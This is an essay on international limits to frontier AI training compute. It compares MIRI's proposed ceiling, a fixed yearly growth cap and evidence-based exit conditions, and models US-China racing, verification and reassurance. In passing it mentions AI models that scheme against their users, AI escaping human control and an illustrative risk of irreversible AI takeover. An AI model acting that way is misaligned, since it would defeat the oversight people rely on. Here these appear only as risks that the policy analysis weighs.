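Some of the people most worried about superintelligence want governments to fix a ceiling and hold it, with no yearly growth, until researchers know how to build more capable AI safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early proposal. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft agreement with a detailed commentary. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly for decades.

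They want every country to join. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### A ceiling below the models already in use

The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 28 times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and GPT-6 Astra about a thousand times as much. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the ceiling. People could keep using all these models, and developers could still build AI for a single safe purpose, such as driving a car.

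The 0.2 OOMs schedule of 2023 starts from the same 10²⁴ but would permit a thousand times as much by 2037.

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system. A ceiling that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low would make the world wait longer than necessary. They also expected methods to improve before any agreement took effect, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would by then produce a more capable model. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations supports their choice, because a ceiling just below the largest runs would have let much of the progress at the frontier continue.

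A ceiling or halt would also be easier to enforce if it started early. As long as every existing model is safe to run, inspectors only have to watch training. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control what people do with models as well, which is far more intrusive. Delay would also let chips spread to more places and give governments time to build secret facilities.

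If methods improve at the pace Scher and colleagues cite, the parties would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year to hold capability still. After a little more than four years, the ban would start at 10²², where the draft now requires only monitoring. Eventually an ordinary home computer could be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at that pace. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's.

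The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

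The parties could change the thresholds during the agreement. An executive council would govern it, and only the United States and China would be members at first, because a small group can revise the terms quickly. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the limits open to debate, but they suggest a strong field of alignment research that has solved problems over several years, and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to take development further. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or stable relations between states.

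### Limits tied to dates and limits tied to evidence

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at some level of compute that nobody can identify in advance. A limit that keeps rising will eventually pass that level. The 0.2 OOMs schedule would pass it in 2032 if the level is 10²⁶ operations and in 2042 if it is 10²⁸, so a hundredfold error in estimating the level moves the date by only ten years. The danger on that date depends on whether researchers have learned to control such a system, which the schedule doesn't take into account. If they learn how in 2030, the schedule holds back useful AI for years, but if they need until 2060, it permits a system that nobody can control.

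*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), which proposed the schedule, drew a version of this objection in its comments. The critic, who preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better, asked whether a fixed exponential rise was meant to relieve pressure in the AI industry, to deliver artificial general intelligence within our lifetimes, or to look reasonable to policymakers.

Nardo deliberately left out any official justification so that people with different reasons could support the same target. The proposal does argue that the economy and society need five to ten years to adapt to a shock like ChatGPT, so faster capability growth would bring little benefit. That may be a good reason to go slowly, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control the systems that become legal in 2042.

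Under a schedule, people who think the next step is dangerous have to show that in time to stop it, whereas under a ceiling the people who want to take the step have to show that it is safe. Scher and colleagues say the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. If they are right, neither side can prove its case, so the step will go ahead under a schedule and be blocked under a ceiling.

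Scher and colleagues prepare for a long halt because of the same uncertainty. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments that have prepared for a halt lasting decades can still end it early if alignment turns out to be easy. Unlike Plan A, their proposal does not rely on AI to do the alignment research, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to build before it is solved.

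How much of this case a government accepts depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. A government that thinks the chance is one in a million has much less reason to accept a ceiling below GPT-4.

### Whether rivals would keep to a halt

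Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, doubts that the race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a state that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 percent chance of extinction. The chance is 60 percent if its rival builds superintelligence first, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

Suppose the state values a world it dominates at 1, a world it shares with its rival at 0.6, and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the state also prefers to hold back. If the rival rushes, the state has strong reasons to rush too. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and an agreement can change those expectations. But the margin is thin, and a state that values the shared world at only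 0.5 would get 0.45 from holding back and would rush either way.

This argument is strongest against a rush to build superintelligence. But a state that secretly trains a model twice the permitted size adds very little to the risk of extinction and may still gain an edge over its rival. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one participant argued that states which think AI is very dangerous will agree on a lower limit and then cheat on it. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when cheating would benefit them.

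A halt that holds would limit yearly power shifts more than any rate cap could. New AI systems would add almost nothing to either side's strength each year, so in Powell's model the yearly shift from AI would be close to zero. Scher and colleagues list wars over capabilities that undermine deterrence among the dangers a halt would reduce. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, which a rate cap applied to each side's own starting point would preserve.

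### What a ceiling gives up

The parties to a ceiling would still have to renegotiate it. They may have to lower it when somebody finds a better method, and eventually they have to decide whether to raise it. Each change would need agreement between rivals who may gain or lose by it. The phrase "established consensus" also leaves a lot of room for argument, and a government that benefits from the standstill can always claim that consensus hasn't been established yet. Under a rate cap, the parties agree on the whole series of increases at the start, although any of them may later regret it.

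The pressure to end the agreement grows each year, because developers could do more and more with the chips and methods they are not allowed to use. Scher and colleagues write that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project gets to superintelligence first against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. A halt would mean giving up useful AI, and it would hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse their new powers to monitor research. But they argue that the present race is more likely than a halt to end in authoritarian rule, because an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

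A rate cap might avoid some of the economic loss, but how much depends on where the cap starts. Nardo's schedule amounted to a halt until 2029, and Nardo expected people to benefit in the meantime as they learned to use the models they had. People would benefit in the same way under MIRI's ceiling. If the economy takes five to ten years to absorb existing models, the economic loss from a halt is smaller in the first few years than it seems, and it grows later.

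Carlsmith supports restraint and thinks a wiser civilisation would use a lot of it, but he objects that the most extreme proposals deal only with what to forbid. The delay is supposed to make time for safety research, so an agreement must also let researchers do that work and include a way to approve new systems when they are ready. He also fears that international restraint could concentrate power over AI or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

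### Plan S

The AI Futures Project describes a long halt, Plan S, as an alternative to its preferred Plan A. In the group's account of the best version, quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, companies stop making frontier AI more capable, the world takes several years to work out a safe path, and then development resumes. Plan A also begins with a halt, so the plans differ mainly in how long the halt lasts.

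The group advises choosing Plan S if the agreement is likely to last and more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it. It advises Plan A if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI would be helpful and safe to use for that research. The group leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so.

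Eli Lifland, one of its members, estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that a slowdown agreement dissolves or loses much of its effect within five years. If the risk stayed the same for the next five, the chance of failure over the decade would be about 60 percent. If the risk were very low, Lifland would rate the two plans as nearly equal, and perhaps prefer Plan S.

The chance that an agreement will fail can also count against Plan A. If the agreement collapses after AI has become more capable, the race resumes closer to superintelligence and with far more hardware. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute under the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

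Supporters of a halt also doubt that regulators could manage Plan A's gradual approach. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague account of a new training technique, which a lenient regulator approves. American regulators hear that the model seems oddly clever, but they have a small staff and many other complaints to investigate. By the time they look into it, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, somebody finds signs that it may make models more inclined to scheme against their users, and reversing it now requires a confrontation between heads of government. The commenter doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A rule against training anything more capable requires fewer of these judgements, and Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S would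 be harder to get wrong.

The same participant would make the halt last by destroying many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden project with 100,000 chips would be much more dangerous if nobody else had many. It might be close to superintelligence while talks about restarting AI dragged on.

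They also disagree about what people would do with the extra decades. One supporter of a long halt wants to use them to make people more intelligent, so that wiser successors can decide what to build. A member of the group replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly, and that smarter people might just race faster.

### Finke's exit conditions

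An agreement to halt needs some rule for when to relax it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

Finke compares possible rules by how accurately they track the real risk, how easily the parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have good precedents. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks the risk poorly. A rule based on progress in safety and in society's readiness tracks the risk well but is harder to verify. Finke puts accuracy first, which favours a rule based on evidence of progress over a fixed time limit.

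People can manipulate both limits that loosen on a set date and limits that loosen when certain conditions are met. Developers who expect a limit to expire on a known date can spend the last years preparing to race, and companies can concentrate their lobbying on the decision to renew. Nardo fixed the schedule's starting point in 2022 because starting from the frontier on the day of the negotiations would give anyone who wants a looser limit a reason to delay them. If relaxation depends on evidence, companies will work hard to pass the chosen test, whether or not it measures safety. If it depends on there being no accidents, someone who wants to keep the limits can cause an accident.

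A test run in good faith can still give misleading results. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output. None of them succeeded in all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends that the parties limit training compute for five years and set up a new organisation at the start, which would use that time to work out conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties would have to accept them before they took effect. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

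A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

| Proposal | Limit in the first five years | What raises it later | If the parties can't agree |
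|---|---|---|---|
| Nardo | Rises tenfold | The date | It keeps rising |
| Scher and colleagues | Stays at 10²⁴ FLOP | A decision by the parties | It stays where it is |
| Finke | Stays fixed | Meeting conditions that the parties have accepted | It ends, unless they agree to extend it |

Finke's proposal begins as a level cap. Like a rate cap, it provides for gradual increases, but these depend on evidence rather than fixed dates. It uses the calendar mainly to force a decision after five years.

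That deadline gives a state that wants the limits gone a strong position. It can reject every set of conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a refusal to agree keeps the ceiling in place. A deadlock could therefore remove the fixed ceiling all at once, the kind of sudden change a rate cap is meant to prevent.

Finke also doesn't specify how large each increase may be. The parties could add a yearly maximum. They would still use evidence to decide whether to raise the limit, but could not raise it by more than that maximum in a year. Each rival would then know the largest increase permitted in any year, but not when it would come.

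## The case against slowing, and other ways to reassure rivals

Any of these limits would require the United States to hold back while it is ahead. On September 13, 2026, a day after Dario Amodei urged the industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether it should. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he thought winning would itself help with the risks. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he thought the warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on unnamed "negative forces".

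Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had made a similar argument in March. He told a technology forum, "We have to move at the speed that victory demands," and promised to "regulate only where we must" (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2026).

Company leaders are divided. In May Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Elon Musk called Trump to argue against an executive order on AI, which the White House was considering after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, led the campaign that stopped it, according to Fortune (2026). That campaign opposed one order, not an agreement on pacing. In August Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. By September, however, Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei.

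Beijing's attitude is harder to read. Rendall and colleagues think China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Mazarr, of the American research institute RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. None of this is an offer to slow down. A government with that outlook might not mind a limit on the largest training runs, but it would have good reason to resist limits on using AI.

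### What a slower pace would cost

If AI is as useful as its supporters expect, slowing it would delay large benefits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that without an agreement to slow down, the world is likely to see a century of technological progress in a decade.

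At the present pace, training compute would grow by about 7 OOMs in ten years. Under a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year, the same growth would take 35 years. If progress depended only on training compute, a medical treatment that AI could have found in 2036 might not be found until 2061. Better methods would shorten the wait, but many people would still die before the treatment came.

Share prices depend on expected growth, so they could fall on the day a cap was announced, long before it held back any model. About 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios, and a record third of American wealth is in shares.

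Data centres could still run if the frontier were slowed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) includes an option that would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers. They would keep earning money from existing models but have less compute for building new ones.

Johnson also objects to the power that limits would give officials. In March he said America will win "if government resists the siren song of control", Fox News reported. The AI Futures Project takes this danger seriously too. Its preferred regulation would rely on outside experts to estimate how much risk each company was creating, and a hostile government could use those estimates to punish companies it disliked. A limit on compute applies to every frontier company equally, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a breach would be easier to catch. Fear of government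 control is therefore a stronger objection to a safety test than to a simple rate cap, although inspectors would need access to the companies either way.

Racing also poses risks to liberty. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

### Whether China would overtake

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability. The group thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models.

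If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would need longer than the present lead to catch up, because they rely on American work. They distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered. A slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal.

These are judgements, and others disagree. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that a Chinese company might need only about six months. The AI Futures Project would therefore treat a slowdown at home as temporary. China might slow down too, because it also wants AI to be safe. If it didn't, and Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. The group expects a domestic slowdown to add at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could add years or decades.

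A year may still be worth having. The group supposes, as an illustration, that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict safety rules might then reduce that risk to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead.

The group also doubts that racing would preserve the lead. American companies cannot yet protect their systems against a determined foreign state, so if they built superhuman AI, China might obtain it soon afterward. The companies might end up further ahead if they improved security quickly and capability slowly.

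If China can copy each advance within months, an American victory won't last long. "Whoever wins AI wins" would then be true only if a lead of a few months were decisive. An intelligence explosion might make it decisive, but that is also when most safety researchers would want to go slowly.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States compete fiercely at first and give up part of its lead for safety work later, when that work would matter most. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington could then impose its terms without unacceptable losses.

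The AI Futures Project agrees with Aschenbrenner that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when capable AI can help with the research. It is confident that hard limits should begin at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. But a government that plans to wait might change its mind, or notice too late that the point had arrived. Some members would impose hard limits today, while others expect little or no benefit from starting so early. A constant yearly limit starting now would use up part of the American lead before the period when the group thinks time is most valuable.

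### Which limit each side would refuse

Governments that agreed about the dangers could still disagree about the terms. The United States has a reason to refuse a cap that holds both countries to the same level of capability, because it would end the American lead, and China has a reason to refuse a cap that allows both the same percentage growth, because it would keep China behind.

Abraham and colleagues use a simple game to show when two countries would rather race. Each country either develops AGI at a cautious pace or accelerates. The first to build it gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both also suffer a loss *c*, which covers risks such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

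If its rival is cautious, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 1.2. When *c* is 1, two cautious countries can expect 7 each, but either could get 7.2 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and end up with 6. When *c* is 2, accelerating alone brings only 6.2, so both do better by staying cautious, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, whatever the value of *c*, because it will bear the shared cost either way.

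Copying makes restraint easier. If the second country can copy most of the first country's gains, so that *B* is 8, the advantage from accelerating falls to 0.4 and is no longer worth a cost of 1.

This game treats the two countries as equals, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal stakes could change the choices. Suppose a uniform rate cap left the United States with a 90 percent chance of being first. With *B* at 4 and *c* at 2, China could expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 from keeping to the cap. If breaking the cap raised its chance to 50 percent, it could expect 7 − 2 = 5. China would then break the cap at a level of danger where two equal countries would keep to it.

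The United States could offer China a larger share of the benefits. If that raised *B* to 6, China could expect 6.4 from complying and 6 from racing. But the United States would have to deliver China's share after it had built AGI and no longer needed China's cooperation, so the offer has the same commitment problem.

Plan A would hand over part of the American advantage in advance, by letting China catch up in compute and by making research public. Forethought worries that if the deal failed, China would start the new race much stronger than it is now and, with its industrial strength, could plausibly come out dominant. If each side carried out the plan's threat to destroy the other's data centres, the American advantage in compute would grow from less than 2:1 to about 10:1, because each country would keep some chips in storage. But China would still have the latest algorithms and, most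 likely, the latest chip technology.

Forethought thinks Chinese dominance would probably produce a single global dictator, but it calls this objection far from decisive because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. It would like versions of the plan that do more to preserve the present balance. Such versions would presumably appeal less to China.

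### Whether power will shift that fast

A rate cap would do little for peace if AI were going to change the balance of power slowly anyway. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant AI would struggle to predict biology or international strategy, where many causes interact and chance plays a large part. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would have to make the products, which could take years. There would then be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest, and the yearly shift in power that Powell describes would stay small without a treaty.

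Events since Mazarr wrote in February 2026 only partly support this view. Axios reports that in April Anthropic revealed that Mythos had taught itself to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Cyberattack is one field among many, so the case fits the prediction of uneven progress, but it also shows that capability in a single field can jump suddenly. If that happened in a field that protects a country's nuclear forces, the average across all fields would do little to reassure that country.

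Some go further and think speed could help keep the peace. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes how faster development of AGI could make relations between rivals more stable. Contributors to the volume disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. If it lies in the ambiguous period, a rate cap would prolong the danger. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI, once it exists, could monitor arms control agreements, make leaders less prone to panic by advising them, and perhaps let states make promises they cannot break.

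### Whether anyone would start a war over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

That conclusion affects which cap to choose. Under a level cap the leader loses ground, so it would be the side with a reason to attack. In the earlier example, chances of victory match shares of compute. If a leader with 72 units stands still while a rival with 10 grows by 58 percent a year, the leader's chance of victory falls by at most 0.11 in any year, well below that example's threshold of 0.25. But the leader can foresee that its rival will reach parity.

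Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a foreign programme. Missiles could hit data centres, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless.

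They aren't fully reassured, though. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take that risk again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. An AI race could also help turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

The danger therefore depends partly on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a dilemma for their advisers. Officials who learn how powerful AI may become may be more tempted to strike, but keeping them uninformed is hardly responsible. A government that signs a rate cap because it fears sudden power shifts also shows its rival that it considers such shifts possible.

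Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. Mazarr thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and because there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

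### Reassurance without a limit

Mazarr would instead have both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would combine this promise with better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, resilience. Governments would disperse and protect their data centres, strengthen cyber defences and prepare society to keep working through a disruption. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that they do not want to restrict the pace of progress. These measures could reduce how much any given advance in AI shifts power, because a rival that can survive a first strike has less to fear from falling behind.

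Patell and Guest propose that the United States keep developing AI but convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see this restraint as a way to protect the United States from attack, not as a favour to its adversaries. They note that American planners during the Cold War sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win.

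How much reassurance a rival needs depends on how worried it is. In the game that Patell and Guest adapt from Fearon and Powell, a rival can start a war now or wait and risk losing its sovereignty. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival should attack when it thinks the chance of that loss is above 10 percent.

Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30 percent chance that the United States would abuse it. The overall chance of abuse is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 4.5 percent, and the rival waits. If the rival is certain that AI can give such power and that the United States would get it, the chance rises to 30 percent. To keep the rival waiting, the United States then has to cut the rival's estimate of its bad intentions by two-thirds. Patell and Guest consider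 restraint much more feasible when the rival has doubts about the first two points than when it is certain of them.

The United States can't reassure a rival just by spending money to look peaceful. Suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100. If it pays 20 today to appear restrained, the money is gone whatever it does later, and domination is still worth 100. An aggressive government would therefore pay as readily as a peaceful one, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Ongoing payments have the same flaw if the government owes them however it behaves.

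A penalty that the United States incurs only if it breaks its word works better, because it reduces the government's gain from doing so. But if breaking its word is worth 100 to the government, a penalty of 20 still leaves a gain of 80. To deter an aggressive government, the penalty has to be at least as large as the prize. Damage to the country's reputation may be much too small, since voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world could ignore foreign opinion. Intentions can also change with a new government, or as a leader becomes arrogant with power.

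Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that need no major technical breakthrough.

| Measure | What the United States would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Repeat its assurances and keep talking | Promises are cheap, and power may change intentions |
| Rules for AI models | Train models to respect other states' sovereignty | Training sometimes fails, and officials could change the rules |
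| Appointments | Choose leaders with a record of restraint | Rivals may not notice, and leaders change |
| Secret weapons programmes | Give Congress more oversight of AI-derived weapons | Rivals may infer that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Make the president consult Congress before a first strike | The law might not cover a fast, automated attack |

The wording of a war powers law would matter a lot. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so it might not meet that definition. The president can also keep most members of Congress from learning about a covert operation, possibly indefinitely, so Patell and Guest suggest tightening the rules on informing Congress as well.

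Their more speculative ideas would create heavier penalties. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But it is hard to find a stake that would still matter to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

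A second idea is an active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. This would reassure rivals only if such weapons made up a large part of the American arsenal and rivals were sure that the United States was not secretly building ordinary ones. Each side would also have a motive to fool the sensors that detect attacks. A weapon that disables itself inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. An automatic switch could also cut the power to important military data centres if the United States struck first, but a false alarm could disable them in a crisis. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today.

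In principle, the United States could fully reassure rivals by building only AI that cannot, or will not, help subjugate another country. But nobody yet knows how to make a capable model refuse reliably. The guarantee would also have to cover every later model the AI helped develop, and every invention with military uses. This might hold back useful research, which would bring back some of the losses that opponents of slowing want to avoid.

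Rivals would also have to confirm that no other powerful AI existed. Patell and Guest think this might mean tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States to rule out secret data centres. A rate cap would require much the same access, so a president who rejected a cap to keep foreign inspectors out could not offer this guarantee either.

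## Would a yearly limit hold capability growth down?

Under a rate cap on training compute, developers could still look for better methods and let a finished model use more computing power on each question. How much the cap slows capability growth depends on how fast other sources of progress improve and whether they would keep improving if compute grew more slowly.

### How fast compute and methods are growing

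The training compute of the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. That growth came from owners installing 1.6 times as many chips each year, with each chip 1.6 times as fast. Training compute can grow faster than the supercomputers only while developers lengthen training runs or get more out of each chip, and both have limits.

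Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year, so for now they can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. If they kept quadrupling their compute while the world tripled its own, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

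Growth might therefore slow down without any agreement. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it, because developers need new data centres, then power plants, and eventually chip factories. It expected the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips in about 2035 instead of 2030. OpenAI had $15 billion of hardware in 2025, and the value of that hardware would have to grow by about 52 percent a year to reach a trillion dollars by 2035. Its computing power would roughly double each year if chips kept getting about 30 percent more cost-effective annually. A cap of 58 percent would restrict growth much less if computing power doubled each year than if it grew fivefold. But growth hasn't slowed so far. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

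*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of algorithmic progress, which are fairly close together. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months means that methods improve by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the factor was about four. Gundlach and colleagues got about three from the prices of open models, after adjusting for falling hardware prices. Three is a reasonable single figure, but none of these estimates covers 2026, when progress sped up by some measures. The table therefore also includes a much faster pace. It compares a cap of 58 percent a year with uncapped growth by a factor of five a year.

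| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth of effective compute under the cap | The same without a cap | Time the cap would need to match ten uncapped years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6× | 5× | 35 years |
| 3× | 4.7× | 15× | 17 years |
| 4× | 6.3× | 20× | 16 years |
| 8× | 13× | 40× | 15 years |

If methods improve threefold a year, ten years of progress would take only 17 years under the cap, and effective compute would still grow more than a hundredfold every three years. To hold growth in effective compute to 58 percent a year, governments would have to cut the permitted training compute by almost half each year, or by 60 percent if methods improve fourfold.

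### Whether better methods depend on more compute

The table doesn't account for the possibility that methods improve more slowly when researchers have less compute. Researchers find many improvements through experiments, which use chips. Epoch AI expects that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments, making new methods harder to discover. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason progress might slow, since it traces most past gains to changes that help more as training runs grow.

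People can find good ideas with small experiments. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, participants have repeatedly broken the record on a single machine with eight H100 chips. But a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers still have to test it at scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, who thinks that getting more out of each unit of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a cap on compute would leave much of that acceleration unaffected, unless the efficiency gains also came from large experiments.

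How much a cap slows progress depends on how far improvements in methods rely on compute growth. Suppose that without a cap, methods improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold. If the pace of methods, counted in OOMs, is proportional to the growth of compute, capping compute growth at 58 percent a year would slow methods to about 1.4 times a year and effective compute to 2.2 times. If only half of the improvement in methods depends on compute growth, effective compute would grow 3.2 times a year. If none of it does, effective compute would grow 4.7 times a year, as in the table. Ten years of uncapped progress would take 35, 23 or 17 years respectively.

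The lower figures apply only if the cap covers all the compute used for research, but most proposals limit the size of a single training run. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would have about a thousand times as much after five years, while the largest permitted run would have grown tenfold. OpenAI could then do a hundred times as many runs of the maximum size as before, or vastly more small experiments. It would also have fewer other uses for its chips. A limit on run size might therefore not slow the search for better methods, and could even speed it up.

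### Sudden changes of pace

A schedule for limiting growth is easier to set when growth has been steady. Since 2024, AI progress has sped up within a short period on several measures, at different times and by different amounts.

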